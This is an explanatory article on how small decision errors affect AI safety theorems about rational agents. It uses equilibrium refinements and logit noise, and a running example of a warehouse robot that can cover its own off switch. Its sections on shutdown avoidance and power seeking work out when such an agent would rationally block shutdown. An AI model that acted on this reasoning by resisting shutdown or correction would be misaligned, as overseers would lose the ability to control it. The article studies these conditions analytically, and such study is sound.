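# Which safety results about ideally rational agents survive small amounts of decision noise

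## Ideal agents, mistakes and what it means for a result to survive

Much of the theory of AI safety consists of theorems about ideally rational agents. Such an agent always picks the action it believes will best serve its goals. Real agents, human or artificial, do this only some of the time. Decision noise is whatever makes an agent sometimes choose an option other than the one it values most. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a paper on software that learns from rewards, models an agent's action as the perfectly rational one plus a random deviation of bounded size. Game theorists have studied since the 1970s how much of a prediction still holds when players make a few mistakes, and their methods also work on safety theorems.

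Five claims recur in this theory. A rational agent preserves its goals, because a later version of itself is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro. Such an agent also avoids shutdown, for much the same reason. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation beside goal preservation among the aims that help with many different final goals. For most goals, the agent does best by keeping its options open, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved for environments with certain symmetries. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an agent unsure of what people want has an incentive to let a human switch it off if the human is somewhat rational. Finally,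 designers can build an agent to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers.

The claims about goals, shutdown and options are warnings, while the claims about deference and corrigibility are reassurances. A little noise could therefore be good or bad news, depending on which theorem no longer holds.

### A robot and its switch

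Most of the vocabulary comes from a small invented example. A robot sorts parcels, and each hour of sorting is worth 1 unit to it. A supervisor can press its off switch only at the end of the first hour. Shutdown is irreversible, and every hour after it is worth 0. The robot can start sorting immediately, or it can spend the first hour fitting a cover over the switch. That hour is worth nothing to the robot, but the cover permanently prevents shutdown.

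The robot discounts the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an hour's work counts for 0.9 if it comes one hour later, 0.81 if it comes two hours later, and so on, so that working for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Suppose the supervisor presses the switch with probability 0.2. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the basic slogan of the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For the robot the sums are:

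- go to work: 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2
- cover the switch: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Covering is worth 0.8 more than going to work. A less patient robot, with γ = 0.5, would go to work, because running for ever is worth only 2 to it, which makes working worth 1.8 and covering worth 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent could meet. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted value.

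So far the supervisor has only been a source of chance. We now give her aims, so that she gains 5 if the robot runs past the first hour and 0 if it does not. A player's best response is any strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains that the idea is appealing because a theory of rational play should not give people who know the theory a reason to depart from it.

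In the obvious equilibrium, the robot leaves the switch open and works, and the supervisor never presses it. The robot gets 10, whereas covering the switch would give it 9, and the supervisor gets 5, whereas pressing would give her 0. In another, odder equilibrium, the supervisor plans to press the switch if she finds it open, so the robot covers it and gets 9 instead of the 1 it would earn before she shut it down. She never finds the switch open, so her plan doesn't lower her payoff, and neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone.

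### Why theorists assume perfect choice

The rewards, environment and discount factor determine which policies are optimal, so a mathematician can prove things about optimal policies without knowing how anyone trained the agent or what mistakes it tends to make. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They acknowledge that "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", but expect their main conclusions to carry over. A successor paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the power-seeking tendencies to some agents that choose imperfectly. Tětek and colleagues call perfect choice and perfect knowledge "probably unattainable in any complex environment".

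The assumption may do no harm, because an almost perfect agent will often behave almost as a theorem predicts. But a theorem can be fragile if it rests on an exact tie. If the supervisor presses with probability 1/9, working and covering are both worth exactly 9 to the robot. A theorist could assume that the robot works when the two options are tied, and then prove that it leaves the switch alone. But even a tiny change in how often the supervisor presses could make covering the better choice, and the result would no longer hold.

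A theorem can also be fragile because it depends on off-path situations, which nobody reaches if everyone plays exactly as the theory predicts. The odd equilibrium in the warehouse has this weakness because it depends on what the supervisor would do with an open switch. If the robot left the switch open by accident, she would lose 5 by carrying out her plan, so she would presumably reconsider. According to van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), the economist Reinhard Selten used a similar game in 1965 to show that players cannot rely on some Nash equilibria.

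The difficulty is general, because checking that an action is optimal requires asking what would follow from the alternatives, which a perfectly rational agent never takes. In a 1975 paper quoted by van Damme, Selten proposed treating "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality". The idea behind trembling-hand perfection is to let every player make every mistake with some tiny probability, so that every situation can be reached, and see which equilibria remain as the probabilities shrink.

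Real systems differ from the agents in these theorems in more ways than decision noise. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading shutdown theorems need substantial further assumptions about what agents believe, care about and learn in training before they support any conclusion about catastrophe. Even a theorem that holds despite any number of mistakes may therefore describe an agent that nobody will build.

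### Four questions about the noise

"Small mistakes" can differ in ways that matter: who makes them, whether worse mistakes are rarer, whether the agents expect them, and whether they happen once or repeatedly.

In the obvious equilibrium, the supervisor means never to press. If she slips with probability ε, working is worth 10 − 9ε to the robot and covering is still worth 9, so the robot should leave the switch alone as long as she slips less than one time in nine. In general, an option that leads by m when the other player does not slip and trails by L when they do remains the better option while ε < m/(m + L). In the warehouse, m is 1 and L is 8. If the options tie exactly when the other player does not slip, m is 0 and the conclusion tolerates no noise.

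The robot's own mistakes, as long as it ignores them, make it follow its best policy less reliably but don't change what that policy is. If it covers the switch by accident one time in a hundred, working is still its best policy, and it follows that policy the other 99 times. The human's errors, by contrast, can change what a rational agent ought to do. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a boundedly rational human, while Tětek and colleagues consider a fallible agent.

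Models of decision noise differ mainly in whether the chance of an error depends on how much the agent would lose by it. Selten's trembles are moments of insanity that occur with a small probability whatever is at stake. The game theorist Roger Myerson objected, in van Damme's account, that people try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes and so make them less often. Logit noise captures this by making the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures the size of the noise. The supervisor loses 5 by pressing, and under logit noise she presses less than one time in nine as long as β is below about 2.4. If she lost only 0.5, the limit would be 0.24.

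The loss that matters is the loss to whoever makes the mistake, which may be far smaller than the loss to everyone else. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, describes asking people whether they would take a sure sum or leave the decision to an anonymous stranger, known to be very sensible. The stranger would then choose between nothing for both of them and a million dollars for the first player with one dollar for the stranger. A rational stranger takes the dollar, but a mistake would cost the stranger only that dollar while costing the first player a million. The people Rosenthal asked were always willing to settle for some sure sum below a million.

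Anticipating its own mistakes can reverse an agent's decision even when the noise stays the same. Suppose the supervisor never presses the switch, but the robot has a 20 per cent chance of knocking it during the first hour. A robot that knows this expects 8.2 from leaving the switch open and 9 from covering it, so it fits the cover and can no longer be shut down. A robot that believes it cannot make mistakes expects 10 from leaving the switch open, so it does that and gets 8.2 on average.

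If the supervisor can make a mistake with the same probability at the end of every hour, instead of only the first, the robot's tolerance for mistakes drops from 1/9 to 1/81, or from about 11 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Each mistake is no more likely to switch the robot off than before, but a robot that is off stays off, so the chance that it has been switched off grows with each hour.

Noise has a more dramatic effect in a game Rosenthal analysed. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass the move on, and in every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once. Rosenthal assumed that each player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in value between them. The last mover gains 1 by stopping and so stops with probability 0.9. Given the 0.1 chance that the last mover passes, the player before expects 8 from stopping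 and 7.3 from passing, and so stops with probability 0.78. As the calculation works back through earlier moves, the case for stopping keeps getting weaker, and the probability of passing reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the opening move.

Selten also assumes that mistakes, which he calls trembles, are independent, so a player who has just seen one does not think further mistakes are any more likely. Rosenthal doubted that anyone should ignore a mistake as evidence about later ones.

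### Slips, false beliefs and wrong goals

The supervisor might press the switch accidentally with her elbow, because she misread a gauge and thought the robot was overheating, or because she cares more about quiet than about parcels. These presses look the same to an onlooker, but only the accidental one is decision noise, an error of choice. Misreading the gauge is an error of belief, and preferring quiet is an error of goal, at least from the parcel owner's point of view.

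*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models different kinds of irrationality by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. The equation defines the value of a situation as the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action can secure. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice produces errors of choice. Distorting the probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, bending the rewards produces loss aversion, and shrinking the discount factor produces short-sightedness.

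Tětek and colleagues make the same distinctions for artificial agents. Their ε-optimizer makes choices that lose at most ε of expected discounted value compared with the best available. They contrast it with agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world or the wrong discount factor. In their model, only errors of choice can make a self-modifying agent get worse and worse.

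The distinction between slips and strange motives also matters when players interpret each other's moves. Van Damme points out that a small initial doubt about what an opponent wants can grow large during play, as the opponent's moves make an unlikely motive more plausible. Equilibria that independent trembles rule out can then become reasonable again. A theorem that holds when players occasionally slip may therefore fail when there is an equally small chance that they have strange motives.

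The boundary is not perfectly sharp. An agent with the right goals and beliefs may still misjudge which option is best because it can examine only a few samples of each option's outcomes. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) mentions such limited sampling as one possible source of error. It belongs with decision noise because the agent chooses an option worth less than another by its own standards.

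### Four verdicts

A theorem about a rational agent often claims both that some option is best and that the agent therefore always takes it. Noise in the agent's choices trivially makes the second claim false, so we need to specify which claim we are testing. Once we have done that, there are four possible outcomes.

- The conclusion survives: it holds at every level of the noise in question. If the train beats the car even on an empty road, a commuter should take the train however erratically other people drive.
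- It survives up to a computable tolerance. A footpath takes 20 minutes, the road takes 30, and a missed turning on the path adds 40, so a walker should take the path if she misses the turning less than one time in four.
- Only its direction survives: the predicted choice is still the likelier one but no longer certain. A shopper who would always buy the cheaper of two identical tins, if nothing ever distracted him, buys it nine times in ten.
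- It fails under arbitrarily small noise. A caretaker unlocks both doors of a hall every morning, and a visitor with no reason to prefer either uses the front one. Give the caretaker any chance at all of forgetting the front door, and none of forgetting the back, and a rational visitor goes round to the back.

The noise tolerance of a result is the largest amount of noise at which its conclusion still holds. Game theorists have often not needed to calculate it, because they generally use trembles to choose among equilibria, as *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* notes, and let the trembles shrink to zero. An engineer can learn little from that test about a supervisor who errs one time in fifty. A more useful standard for this supervisor is the ε-robust equilibrium in *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (2020), where each player would keep the same action despite a small chance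 ε that the others deviate. If the supervisor can press the switch only once, the equilibrium in which the robot works and she leaves the switch alone meets this standard for every ε below 1/9. The equilibrium in which the robot covers the switch for fear of her plan fails it for every ε above zero.

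## Trembles: testing a prediction against rare mistakes

The equilibrium in which the robot covers its switch stops being an equilibrium if there is any chance that the robot leaves the switch open by accident. Selten turned this kind of check into a general test, trembling-hand perfection, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). Myerson had independently reached a similar idea in a 1974 student paper, which he later published in *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium* (1996).

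A small two-player game shows how the test works. The players choose at the same time, the first between Up and Down and the second between Left and Right. Both get 1 if they choose Up and Left, and otherwise both get 0. (Up, Left) is a Nash equilibrium because either player would lose 1 by switching alone. (Down, Right) is also a Nash equilibrium. If the second player chooses Right, the first gets 0 from either action and has no reason to switch, and the same is true of the second player if the first chooses Down.

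### The perturbed game

Selten's test has three steps.

1. Make mistakes possible. In the perturbed game, a player carries out the intended strategy with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε the player has a lapse, and a totally mixed strategy, meaning one that gives every action some positive probability, determines the action instead. The players' lapses are independent.
2. Find the Nash equilibria of the perturbed game, where players allow for mistakes when they choose what to intend.
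3. Let ε shrink towards zero. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if equilibria of the perturbed games get closer and closer to it.

For simplicity, suppose each player takes the unintended action with probability ε. If the second player intends Right, the first player gets 1 with probability (1 − ε)ε by intending Up and ε² by intending Down. At ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 0.0099 and 0.0001. Up is better for every ε below one half, and by the same calculation, Left is better for the second player. So the perturbed games have no equilibrium near (Down, Right), however small ε is, and only (Up, Left) is perfect.

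Up weakly dominates Down, which means that Down is never better and sometimes worse. In a game with two players and two actions each, the perfect equilibria are exactly the equilibria that avoid weakly dominated actions. Selten also proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

### How much error a margin can absorb

An action's margin is enough to calculate a minimum noise tolerance. Suppose an action beats every alternative by at least Δ when the other players do as predicted, and all the payoffs lie between −M and M. If somebody else trembles, the worst case is that the action pays −M where an alternative would have paid M, so the action trails by at most 2M. If the chance that anyone else trembles is ε, the action's average lead is at least

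(1 − ε)Δ − 2Mε,

and this is positive as long as

ε < Δ/(Δ + 2M).

This is the m/(m + L) formula from the warehouse example, with the loss L set to its largest possible value. The robot's payoffs run from 1 to 10. Subtracting 5.5 from each changes none of its choices and puts the payoffs between −4.5 and 4.5, so leaving the switch open is certain to stay best while the supervisor slips less than one time in ten. This is slightly less accurate than the exact figure of one in nine because the rule uses only the margin and the range of payoffs.

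Doubling every payoff leaves the tolerance unchanged, because only the ratio of Δ to M matters. If an agent prefers an action by 1 when payoffs range from −100 to 100, that preference is guaranteed to hold only while others make mistakes in fewer than about one in 200 decisions. The tolerance for each person also shrinks as more people are involved. If any of ten supervisors could press the robot's switch, each would have to err less than about one time in a hundred to keep the chance of at least one mistake below one in ten.

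An equilibrium is strict if every player's action has a positive margin, and under the rule it then tolerates small enough mistakes of any pattern. At an exact tie, Δ is zero, so the rule guarantees no tolerance. A tied action may still be optimal if the mistakes happen to favour it, as Up is when the second player intends Right, but mistakes in the other direction make it suboptimal, however small they are.

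### When costly mistakes are rarer

Selten put no limit on which mistakes are likely, so some strange equilibria pass his test. The lecture slides *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) include an example of Myerson's that adds one disastrous option, here called Wreck, to the game above. Each number is the payoff to both players.

| | Left | Right | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Down | 0 | 0 | −7 |
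| Wreck | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Wreck is never better than Down or Right, yet adding it makes (Down, Right) a perfect equilibrium. Suppose the second player intends Right but slips to Left with probability a and to Wreck with probability b. The first player's expected payoff is then a − 9b from Up and −7b from Down, so Down is better whenever a is less than 2b. If the two slips are equally likely, the first player does best by choosing Down, and by symmetry the second does best by choosing Right.

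Myerson's proper equilibrium rules this out. If one action is a worse response than another, the player may choose it at most ε times as often, and ε again shrinks to zero. When the first player is almost certainly playing Down, slipping to Wreck lowers the second player's payoff by about 7, while slipping to Left barely changes it. So b can be at most εa, and Up becomes the better choice again once ε is below one half. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Logit noise goes further and specifies how much rarer mistakes are when they lower the player's payoff more.

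### Games with several moves

Selten's earlier test, from 1965, is now called subgame perfection. It requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game on its own. Everything after an open switch is such a part, so this test is enough to reject the supervisor's plan to press the switch if she finds it open.

Now suppose the robot can start with either the large parcels or the small ones, and the supervisor can't see which. When she finds the switch open, she doesn't know which parcels the robot started with, so she is not at the start of a self-contained game. Subgame perfection therefore no longer applies to her plan, although the plan is as foolish as before. Van Damme describes a game with this structure. Trembles rule the plan out, because they give both possibilities a positive probability and pressing lowers her payoff by 5 in either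 case. For games like this, Selten lets a player tremble separately at every decision and treats each decision as if a different agent made it, where all of a player's agents have the same payoffs.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson approached the same problem in 1982 through what players believe in off-path situations. Their sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief, at each decision, about what has happened so far. The strategies must be best given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as everyone's trembles shrink to zero. This limit depends on how likely the trembles are relative to one another. If the robot starts on the large parcels by mistake with probability ε and on the small ones with probability 3ε, a supervisor who finds the switch open should give the small parcels a probability of 3/4, however small ε is. If the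 probabilities are ε² and ε, she should become certain of the small parcels as ε shrinks.

Sequential equilibrium is a weaker test than Selten's because trembles affect only players' beliefs about past moves, and players don't have to guard against future trembles. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, but the imperfect equilibrium (Down, Right) in the two-by-two game is sequential too, because, as van Damme notes, every Nash equilibrium is sequential when all players move once, at the same time.

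Selten's players guard against their own future mistakes as well as other people's, which can make them oddly timid. The game theorist Jean-François Mertens illustrated this with a vote. Two players vote by secret ballot on which of them will do an easy job, and both get 1 if it goes well and 0 otherwise. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss decides who does it. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the job and never fails.

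Suppose the second player votes for herself and would botch the job 1 per cent of the time, while the first player would botch it 2 per cent of the time. The job goes well with probability 0.985 if he votes for himself and 0.99 if he votes for her, so he votes for her. If he ignored his own future mistakes, he would compare 0.995 with 0.99 and vote for himself. Without mistakes, the job would go well however the players voted, so even error rates this small can determine his choice.

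In quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, players reason in this more confident way. They allow for other people's past and future mistakes but assume that they will make none themselves from now on, even if they have already made some. Both players then vote for themselves. Under Selten's definition, at least one of them always votes for the other, although someone sure of doing the job properly could never lose by voting for himself. Blume and Meier point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) that Selten's perfect equilibria can include dominated strategies in games with several moves. Still, allowing for one's own future mistakes can help, as it did for the clumsy warehouse robot.

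### Surviving some trembles and surviving all of them

An equilibrium is perfect if at least one pattern of vanishing trembles supports it. This is a weak standard for a safety result, since a designer can't choose which mistakes people will make. In 1981 Akira Okada proposed a stronger one, strict perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern. Strict equilibria meet this standard, but in some games no equilibrium does. The caretaker's hall is one such game. The visitor should avoid whichever door the caretaker is more likely to forget, so each choice survives some trembles but not others.

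In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Mertens responded by testing sets of equilibria. Van Damme reports that their first definition of strategic stability called a set stable if it was a minimal closed set of equilibria such that, whatever small trembles the players make, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In the hall example, the set containing both doors meets this definition, although neither door does alone. A theorist can still predict that the visitor will almost always get in, without predicting which door she will use. The first definition sometimes excluded every equilibrium that makes sense in off-path situations, and Mertens later corrected it.

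Stability also changes how players interpret a surprise. Suppose a man can stay at home, which gives him and a friend 2 each, or go out, in which case each of them must pick one of two restaurants without consulting the other. If they pick the same one, whoever likes it better gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they pick different ones, both get 0. In one perfect equilibrium, he stays at home because she would pick her own favourite. If he goes out after all, she assumes he slipped and picks her favourite anyway. But going out and picking her favourite would earn him at most 1, which is less than he gets at home, so he more plausibly means to go to his own favourite. She should then meet him there, and he would get 3 by going out. The equilibrium therefore fails Kohlberg and Mertens's test, but it passes Selten's because under that test she can still believe he slipped.

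### Slips compared with changes in payoffs

A theorist can also test an equilibrium by slightly changing the payoffs, which may give the opposite result. *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1987) shows this with the same two-by-two game. (Down, Right) fails against every pattern of trembles, but it becomes a strict equilibrium if both players get a tiny bonus for playing it, because each would lose the bonus by switching. The same change works for any equilibrium of a simultaneous game in which nobody randomises, so a theorist who isn't quite sure of the payoffs can't reject any of these equilibria. However, the smaller the bonus, the rarer the slips must be for the equilibrium to survive. With a bonus of 0.01, Down stays best only while the second player slips less than about one time in a hundred.

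A small chance of very different payoffs can justify the supervisor's plan to press an open switch, but a tiny bonus can't, because pressing lowers her payoff by 5. An example from Fudenberg and colleagues carries over to the warehouse. Suppose one robot in a thousand has a fault that would lower the supervisor's payoff by 5 if it ran past the first hour. A robot knows whether it is faulty, the supervisor doesn't, and faulty robots always leave the switch open. In one equilibrium, sound robots cover their switches, so a supervisor who finds an open switch concludes that the robot is faulty and presses it. A sound robot gets 9 by covering the switch and would get only 1 by leaving it open, so nobody has a reason to change. The argument also holds if only one robot in a million is faulty.

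Slips would undermine her inference. If a sound robot accidentally leaves its switch open more often than about one time in a thousand, an open switch is more likely to be the result of a slip than a fault, and she should not press. Whether she should press therefore depends on whether slips are rarer than faults.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this kind can justify every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The result requires that one player might know something about another player's payoffs that the other player doesn't. If the robot had private knowledge only about its own payoffs, the supervisor would know that pressing lowers her payoff by 5, and her plan would fail again.

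In 1973, John Harsanyi had used small doubts about payoffs to defend a different kind of equilibrium, in which players randomise. The options they randomise between must be exactly tied, so the margin rule gives no reason to expect any particular choice. For example, two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Each gets 3 if both give way and 0 if both push on. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each gives way with probability 2/3.

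Now subtract a small private amount, drawn uniformly from between −A and A, from each driver's payoff for giving way. Almost every driver then has a strict preference and acts on it. The share who give way is 1/2 + 1/(4A + 6), which is 60 per cent when A is 1, about 65.6 per cent when A is 0.1, and approaches 2/3 as A shrinks. This is called purification, and it makes the overall frequency predictable even though each driver's choice depends on a tiny private amount. Harsanyi's theorem covers almost all games, with exceptions such as equilibria that involve weakly dominated actions.

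Even a strict equilibrium that tolerates frequent mistakes can fail if players are unsure what others believe. Suppose two people gain 1 each if they both lift a crate, a person who lifts alone loses 2, and anyone who doesn't lift gets 0. If both plan to lift, the plan tolerates independent slips up to one time in three. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how a much smaller doubt can spread. In a version of his example, the two exchange confirmations, each of which may get lost, and the first person refuses to lift only after receiving one particular, very large number of messages. At a neighbouring message count, the second person thinks the chance of that refusal is above one third and so doesn't lift. This makes lifting too risky for the first person at the next count, and the same reasoning applies to each count in turn, so nobody lifts at any count.

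The probability of the original refusal can be arbitrarily small. The margin rule still holds, because it uses the probability a player assigns when choosing, given what that player knows by then. Kajii and Morris (1997) show that many games with strict equilibria have no equilibrium that is robust to every small doubt of this general kind.

Doubt also limits how far players can reason about one another. Theorists often delete weakly dominated strategies in repeated rounds, since each round can leave more strategies weakly dominated. Dekel and Fudenberg showed in 1990 that when players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs, rationality justifies only one such round. After that, players can rule out only strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

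### Are the trembles arbitrary?

Kreps objected in 1990 that these tests don't explain the mistakes, even though the results may depend on them. The visitor can't use any theory of rational choice to work out which door the caretaker is more likely to forget. Van Damme concludes that if a model is incomplete, a theorist needs to know what it leaves out to say which equilibria would survive.

The choice of definition rarely matters, but safety designs may be an exception. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen combine their own proof with a 1994 result by Lawrence Blume and William Zame to show that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, meaning all games except those whose payoffs satisfy some exact equality, such as a tie. A safety designer may create a tie on purpose, for instance by making an agent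 exactly indifferent to shutdown.

Another approach is to explain the trembles. In a simultaneous game, a player who trembles independently is mathematically equivalent to a player who has a small chance of being someone else, who is committed to another action. A theorist can then ask how common such people are and whether finding one in one role makes it more likely that there is one in another. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* assumes no mistakes and identifies preferences under which perfect and proper equilibria result from fully rational behaviour. Roughly, a player with these preferences chooses the best action against what the others will almost certainly do, and considers less likely possibilities only to break ties.

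Neither reply settles which door the visitor should use, and only facts about the caretaker could. An engineer needs much less information if an action has a positive margin. The margin rule holds for every pattern of mistakes, so the engineer needs only an upper limit on how likely the others are to make a mistake, given what the agent knows when it chooses.

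## Logit noise and mistakes that recur

The margin rule needs an upper limit on how often people make mistakes, and logit noise offers a way to estimate one from what a mistake would cost them. If v(a) is the value of option a, an agent with logit noise chooses it with probability

exp(v(a)/β) ÷ (the sum of exp(v(b)/β) over all available options b).

With only two options, the chance of choosing the worse one depends on the margin Δ:

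error rate = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/β)).

| Margin Δ | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| β | 27% |
| 2β | 12% |
| 5β | 0.7% |
| 10β | 0.005% |

β is an amount of payoff, so it has the same units as the margin. If a supervisor's β is 2 when payoffs are in dollars, it is 200 when they are in cents. An engineer who knows only that someone's β is 2 therefore knows nothing about how often that person errs.

If β stays fixed, multiplying all the stakes by ten cuts an error rate of 27% to 0.005%. People may not improve that much. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices were no less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. An older rule, proposed by the psychologist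 Duncan Luce in 1959, fits that pattern better. It makes choice probabilities depend on the ratios between payoffs, which stay the same when every payoff grows tenfold. An engineer who estimates β from low-stakes decisions may therefore badly underestimate how often people err when more is at stake.

### Misjudging values or saving effort

Psychologists studied noisy choice by asking people which of two lights was brighter. People were rarely wrong when the difference was large, and did little better than guessing when it was tiny. Economists apply the same idea to payoffs. The agent perceives each option's value plus a random error, β × e, and picks the option that looks best.

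Suppose the errors e are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, for which e is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The difference between two such errors is then at most x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The better option looks better as long as the worse option's error exceeds its own by less than Δ/β, which happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β)). The remaining probability is the error rate above. Each scaled error, β × e, has a standard deviation of about 1.28β.

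The same formula describes an agent that sees every value correctly but must make an effort to choose precisely. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the options' probabilities p, which is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Suppose the agent sets its probabilities to maximise expected value plus β times entropy. If p is the probability of the better of two options, raising p increases expected value at a rate of Δ and reduces the entropy term at a rate of β ln(p/(1 − p)). These rates are equal when p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β)).

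Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, notes the parallel with rational inattention, a theory in which people choose imprecisely because attention takes effort. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) extends the link between random errors and the effort of being precise beyond the logit formula to a much broader class of errors.

The formula makes a mistake more likely when there are several equivalent ways to make it, a problem the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. If the supervisor in the warehouse never presses the switch, the robot loses 1 by covering it. With β = 1, the robot covers it 27 per cent of the time. If the robot can choose between a red cover and a blue one, it covers the switch 42 per cent of the time, and with three colours 52 per cent, although the colour makes no difference to anyone.

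An agent with K inferior options that each trail the best one by Δ chooses one of them with probability K/(K + exp(Δ/β)). To choose the best option more than half the time, it needs Δ to exceed β ln K, which is about 6.9β for an agent with a thousand equally bad ways to interfere with its switch. The formula assumes that a thousand similar acts are a thousand separate chances of a mistake, but whether they are depends on how the mistakes arise.

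### When everyone's choices are noisy

In a game, one player's mistakes change what the other player's options are worth. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modeled this by assuming that players choose noisily and expect others to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, where players' noisy responses to the choice probabilities they expect produce exactly those probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists in the games they studied.

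Take two hunters who must each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A stag gives each of them 4 if they both hunt it, but someone who hunts it alone gets 0. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other does. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 4p to the other, so a logit equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp((3 − 4p)/β)).

With β = 1, suppose each hunter starts by expecting the other to hunt stag half the time. Stag is then worth 2 and hare 3, so each would hunt stag only 27 per cent of the time. But if each expects 27 per cent, stag is worth only 1.08, and the probability of hunting it drops to 13 per cent. Repeating the calculation lowers it to 8 per cent, and it eventually settles at 5.9 per cent, which is the only equilibrium.

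With β = 0.25, there are three equilibria. In one, the hunters almost never hunt stag, and in the other two they do so about 87 and 97 per cent of the time. The most cooperative equilibrium disappears once β rises above about 0.28, at which point each hunter fails to hunt stag only 7.5 per cent of the time.

Hunting stag tolerates a much higher error rate when trembles occur at a fixed rate. Its payoff is 1 higher than the alternative's if the other hunter cooperates and 3 lower otherwise, so it stays the better choice until the other fails one time in four. Under logit noise, each hunter's mistakes reduce the other's expected gain from hunting stag, which makes both hunters' mistakes more common. An engineer who measures a 3 per cent error rate in people with reliable partners can't assume that the rate will stay the same when their partners are just as fallible.

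This feedback can move behaviour far from any Nash equilibrium. In laboratory versions of Rosenthal's game of stopping or passing, fewer than 10 per cent of first players make the equilibrium choice of stopping at once, according to Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. When players could win thousands of dollars, they tended to stop earlier, but most still passed at the first opportunity.

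Noise can also make predictions more stable. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn together by trial and error and so can only estimate their payoffs. An arbitrarily small change in these estimates can make a Nash equilibrium jump. The paper's version of quantal response equilibrium, in which the programs are also averse to risk, changes only gradually.

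### As the noise disappears

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as β shrinks to zero. In the stag hunt, the three logit equilibria approach never hunting stag, hunting it three quarters of the time, and always hunting it.

To select one of them, McKelvey and Palfrey start with infinite noise, where players choose at random, and follow the equilibrium as β falls. In the stag hunt, p starts at 50 per cent, falls to 40 per cent when β is about 3.5 and 5.9 per cent when β is 1, and ends at zero. The method therefore selects hare, although both hunters would do better with stag. In generic games, the method gives a unique answer. Hou (2026) shows how to compute such paths in games with several moves, where the number of possible strategies grows exponentially.

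The limit does not have to be trembling-hand perfect. The following story illustrates this with a game from Velez and Brown (2018), *Empirical equilibrium*. A cyclist can take the road, which is always worth 2 to her, or a path through a gate, which is worth 2 if the keeper opens the gate and 0 if he doesn't. The keeper always does better by opening it. He gets 2 rather than 1 if she takes the road, and 3 rather than 0 if she takes the path.

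The road weakly dominates the path, so trembling-hand perfection requires the cyclist to take the road. Under logit noise, however, her probability of taking it approaches 50 per cent as β shrinks to zero. With β = 1, the keeper forgets the gate 13 per cent of the time, and the cyclist takes the road 57 per cent of the time. With β = 0.25, he forgets it about three times in 10,000, and she takes the road 50.07 per cent of the time. The keeper's error rate falls exponentially, roughly as exp(−2/β), while the cyclist's own noise falls only in proportion to β, so the risk at the gate shrinks faster than her ability to notice it improves.

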